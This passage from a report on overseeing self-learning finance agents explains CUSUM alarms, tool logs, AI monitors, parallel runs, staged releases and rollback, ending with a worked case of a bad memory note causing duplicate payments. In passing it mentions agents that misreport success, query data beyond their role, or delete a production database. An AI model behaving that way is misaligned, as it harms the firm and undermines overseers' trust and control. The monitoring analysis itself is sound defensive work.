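| 2 | 8.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 3 | 32.2 years | 4.1 years |

At a threshold of 3, the yearly false-alarm rate is about the same as in the payments example, but the owner waits four years for a true alarm instead of a day. In a typical month after the agent loses its skill, the running total rises by about 0.04, while chance moves it up or down by about 0.29. Lowering the threshold to 1 shortens the wait to about nine months but causes a false alarm every 17 months. Even if the Sharpe ratio fell from 1 to −3, a test designed for that drop would need about seven months to detect it at the lower of these two false-alarm rates.

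A better test would not shorten the delay much, because a day's profit contains so little information. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that, as false alarms become rare, no method can have an average delay shorter than about ln(A)/D.

Fund investors have long faced this problem. Yashchin, Philips and Stein applied CUSUM to fund managers in 2003, when a common claim was that it takes 40 years to tell whether a manager beats the market. They found that the test could take 40 months to detect a manager who merely matched the market. Morgan Stanley's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025) describes a newer version that also compares each manager with similar ones, which is sensible because it removes some of the luck they share. But 40 months is still a long time to leave a failing agent in charge of a portfolio.

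Monitoring behaviour reveals a change much faster than monitoring profits, even in trading. Suppose an agent places 50 orders a day and normally cancels 20% of them, but cancels 40% after an update. If orders are independent, CUSUM would detect the change in about two and a half trading days, again with one false alarm in 32 years. The alarm gives a person something specific to investigate several years before profits would. It doesn't show that the agent is losing money or breaking the law, because the agent may have a good reason to cancel more orders.

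The one-day result for payments also depends on generous assumptions. The firm has to learn about each wrong payment quickly. If it finds out only when a supplier complains two months later, the alarm will be two months late. The firm also has to make many payments. The wholesaler makes only about 1,000 a month, so the same test would take around four weeks there. Errors also often come in groups, as when an agent misreads every invoice from one supplier. Eight such errors would add about 18 to the total and set off the alarm by themselves, so false alarms would happen more often than once in 32 years unless the firm counted each group as one event.

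A firm can run a separate CUSUM test on each measure and act on the first alarm. Zhang and colleagues proved that this is close to the best possible method when false alarms are rare, even if the noise in the measures is correlated. But each added test makes false alarms more frequent, so four independent tests that each give a false alarm once in 32 years will together give one about once in eight years.

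### Intermediate steps and tool use

Counting wrong payments can reveal a problem only after the agent has made some. The agent's log may reveal it earlier. The Asian Banker's account of the Financial Stability Board's June draft notes that an agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. The Board suggests recording the agent's reasoning at each decision, the data and tools it used, and the outcome, including what the agent counted as success.

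For the $4,180 packaging invoice, a normal log would show that the agent read the invoice, looked up the purchase order, compared the bank details and queued the payment. Some departures from this pattern justify an alarm the first time. A payments agent has no reason to open the payroll database, and the Board's draft treats queries beyond what the task needs as a possible sign that the agent is exceeding its role or that someone is misusing it. Other departures matter only if they become more frequent. An agent that looks up an order twice may just have received an error message, so the firm could apply CUSUM to the rate of repeated lookups.

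Missing steps are just as informative. In the simulated lender described earlier, an alarm that went off when the books had not been closed for 60 days would have exposed GPT-5.4's neglect years before the cash ran out.

The agent's record of what it counted as success can expose a false reconciliation. If the agent writes "ledger matches bank" right after posting a $4,180 miscellaneous expense with no invoice, a reviewer has good reason to check that entry.

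Records of tool use are better evidence than the agent's explanations, provided that the tools write the records and the agent can't edit them. But they don't show poor judgement by an agent that uses the right tools, as in many of the failed accounting tasks described earlier.

A log also comes too late to stop some actions. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only one command. The software has to check requests like that before the tool carries them out. Each check adds a delay, which participants at Mila's meeting saw as a real drawback of safety controls, especially in complex agent systems. An extra second hardly matters for an invoice due in 30 days, but it may matter a lot for a card payment or a trade.

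### AI monitors

A second AI model can read the agent's logs and flag suspicious payments. It can detect problems that are hard to define in a rule, such as a freight charge that makes no sense for the goods. According to The Asian Banker, the International Organization of Securities Commissions reported in May 2026 that some of its member regulators were experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems, an approach it calls "AI as a judge".

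The usefulness of such a monitor depends heavily on how rare errors are. Suppose it catches 97% of wrong payments and flags 2% of correct ones.

| Per 1,000 payments | Error rate of 0.1% | Error rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong payments flagged | about 1 | 9.7 |
| Correct payments flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | 5% | 33% |

In normal times, 19 out of 20 flags are false alarms. Checking all 21 daily flags at three minutes each would take about an hour. That is manageable, but reviewers could start approving flagged cases without properly checking them.

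Detection is much slower if nobody checks the flags. When the agent fails, the flag rate rises from 2.1% to just 2.95%, and CUSUM needs about ten days to detect the difference. If the clerk checks every flag and the firm counts only the confirmed errors, the delay falls back to about 1.2 days. A noisy monitor can therefore support fast detection, but only if someone checks its flags.

The best detection rate described so far is 97–98%, for the monitor that checked an agent's memories in two simulated offices, but about half its warnings were false alarms. It is hard to say how well such results carry over to a real payments department. The AI Security Institute wrote in December 2026 that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. It also warned that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

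A firm can test its monitor by planting known errors. If the monitor flags 97 out of 100, its true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 91% and 99%. The test provides little evidence about other kinds of error. A self-learning agent may start making new kinds after the test, so the firm needs to repeat the test with fresh examples.

The most serious weakness of monitors is that they can share the agent's errors. Even a monitor from another company may miss some of the same mistakes as the agent, and one that catches 97% of errors on average may miss nearly every case of a particular mistake. The Financial Stability Board similarly considers benchmarks most helpful when they come from different data or methods. For payments, that means giving the monitor the bank's records and the original documents instead of the agent's summary.

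Participants at Mila's meeting reported that simple rules sometimes work better than complex models in fraud detection. I would use ordinary programs wherever a rule can be written exactly, and keep the AI monitor for the rest.

### Controlling updates

Monitoring finds a bad update after it has started to affect payments. A firm can also test each update before giving it any authority, by comparing it with a fixed reference version of the agent. The reference version is a read-only copy of the agent's model, notes, tools and instructions. If a supplier might withdraw the model, the firm should also save the reference version's decisions on a fixed set of invoices.

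In a parallel run, the new version receives the same invoices as the current one and records what it would do, but it has no access to the payment system. The Financial Stability Board calls the new version the challenger and the current one the champion. Suppose the two disagree on 30 of 1,000 invoices. A clerk can check those 30 in an hour and a half, while checking all 1,000 would take 50 hours. If she checks only the disagreements, she will miss any mistake that both versions make. The run also can't show how suppliers or markets would respond to the new version's actions.

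Parallel runs also make profit a somewhat better signal of failure. Detecting a fall in a trading agent's Sharpe ratio from 1 to 0 takes 4.1 years using its returns alone. If those returns have a correlation of 0.9 with those of its frozen reference version, subtracting the reference version's returns cuts this to about 1.4 years, as long as the reference version keeps its skill. This comparison detects harm from learning, but not a market change that hurts both versions equally.

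The firm should then repeat its safety tests, including the ones the first version passed. The Board's draft calls for this. If a version makes no unsafe payment in 300 independent tests, the firm can rule out only failure rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. A version that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

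The next step is a staged release, in which the new version handles perhaps 10% of payments before it handles them all. With an error rate of 1%, CUSUM raises the alarm after about 1,160 payments and 12 errors at either stage, but those errors take 12 days to accumulate at the 10% stage instead of one. If staff are slow to respond, or the firm learns about errors late, each extra day at the 10% stage produces a tenth as many errors as it would after full release.

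Rollback means returning the agent to an earlier version. The firm has to restore everything the agent can change, because the harmful rule may be in a note or a saved program rather than in the model. Recording the agent's version number with every payment helps staff find all the payments a bad version made. Rollback also deletes any useful lessons the agent has learned since the saved version, along with the harmful one.

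All of this takes time, and slow approval removes some of the benefit of learning. Suppose 19 out of 20 updates are good and save $200 a day each, while a bad one costs $20,000 before someone stops it. If a review catches 80% of bad updates, it prevents an average loss of 5% × 80% × $20,000, or $800 per update. Each day of review delays the savings from good updates, which costs an average of 95% × $200, or $190. The review is therefore worthwhile if it takes no more than about four days. If a bad update would cost $200,000, even a six-week review would be worthwhile.

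The right amount of checking therefore depends on what the agent can do. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, suggests in its framework for bank examiners that controls could increase with the consequences of failure. It notes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with drafting (OCC, 2026).

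Delay also does more harm in some jobs than in others. A new rule against card fraud may be nearly useless after two weeks if the criminals have changed tactics. EvolveTrade's instructions change every five trading days, so a five-day review of each version would end just as the next one was ready. One compromise is to let an update take effect at once if it only makes the agent hold more invoices, and to review any update that lets it pay more invoices before it takes effect. The firm would still have to watch for a build-up of needless holds.

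Frequent updates also make alarms harder to interpret. If an agent changes ten times a day and the alarm takes a day to sound, any of the last ten changes could be the cause. Grouping updates into weekly releases makes the cause much easier to find.

### A bad note, from first payment to recovery

Suppose a distributor's agent makes 1,000 payments a day, which leave in one batch at 4 p.m. Suppliers sometimes reissue an invoice under a new number to correct an address, and the agent has always held these for a clerk. On Monday morning, after the clerk has released several in a row, the agent saves a note: "Reissued invoices are fine to pay." The note omits that the clerk also cancelled the original invoices, so the agent now pays both.

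The distributor lets notes take effect immediately. Its duplicate check looks for repeated invoice numbers, so it misses these payments. But each night, other software compares the bank's records with the purchase orders and finds any order the firm has paid twice. Wrong payments rise from one a day to ten, averaging $4,000 each.

| Time | Event | Extra money wrongly paid |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | The agent saves the note | $0 |
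| Monday, 4 p.m. | The first affected batch leaves | $36,000 |
| Tuesday, 6 a.m. | The CUSUM total reaches 14.1, below the threshold of 16.3 | $36,000 |
| Tuesday, 4 p.m. | The second affected batch leaves | $72,000 |
| Wednesday, 6 a.m. | The total reaches 28.1 and the alarm sounds | $72,000 |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | A manager suspends the agent's access to payments | $72,000 |

The input test detects nothing because suppliers are sending the same kinds of invoice as before. Monitoring the agent's actions could have caught the failure sooner. On Monday the agent queued reissued invoices for payment without a clerk's release, which it had never done before. An alarm for that would have sounded before the first batch of payments went out, and the firm would have lost nothing.

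To contain the failure, the manager withdraws the agent's authority before Wednesday's batch, and clerks release the urgent payments themselves. The staff then run Monday's and Tuesday's invoices through the frozen reference version. Most of the differences between the two versions' results involve reissued invoices, which leads the staff to the note.

Recovery takes longer. The staff restore Friday's version of the agent, including its notes and saved programs, because anything the agent wrote after Monday morning may depend on the bad note. They review the other new notes and put back the useful ones. They ask the suppliers to return the duplicate payments or credit them against future bills. Before the agent resumes, they compare the ledger with the bank's records, add reissued invoices to the safety tests and move the purchase-order check ahead of the daily batch. The OCC framework covers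 a bank's ability to detect, contain, recover from and remediate an agent's failures while critical work continues.

If the loss rate is steady, the total loss is

loss = loss per day × (days to detect + days to respond)

The nine extra errors cost $36,000 a day. If the distributor eventually recovers 70% of that, it loses $10,800 a day. The table counts payment days and shows how the total depends on each part of the formula.

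| Case | Loss per day | Days to detect | Days to respond | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff respond the same morning | $10,800 | 2 | 0 | $21,600 |
| Staff respond two days later | $10,800 | 2 | 2 | $43,200 |
| The new version handles 10% of payments, and staff respond two days later | $1,080 | 12 | 2 | $15,120 |
| The firm waits for suppliers to complain | $10,800 | 60 | 0 | $648,000 |

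The staged release has the slowest alarm of the three cases with monitoring but the smallest loss. Waiting for complaints costs 30 times as much as responding promptly to the alarm, although the agent makes the same mistake either way.

The formula understates the loss if the agent bases new notes on the bad one and its error rate keeps rising. It also shows that detection is not enough when losses build faster than people can respond. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so it would have lost about $30 million even if an alarm had sounded immediately and staff had stopped the trading three minutes later. At that speed, only a limit that software enforces automatically can keep the loss small.
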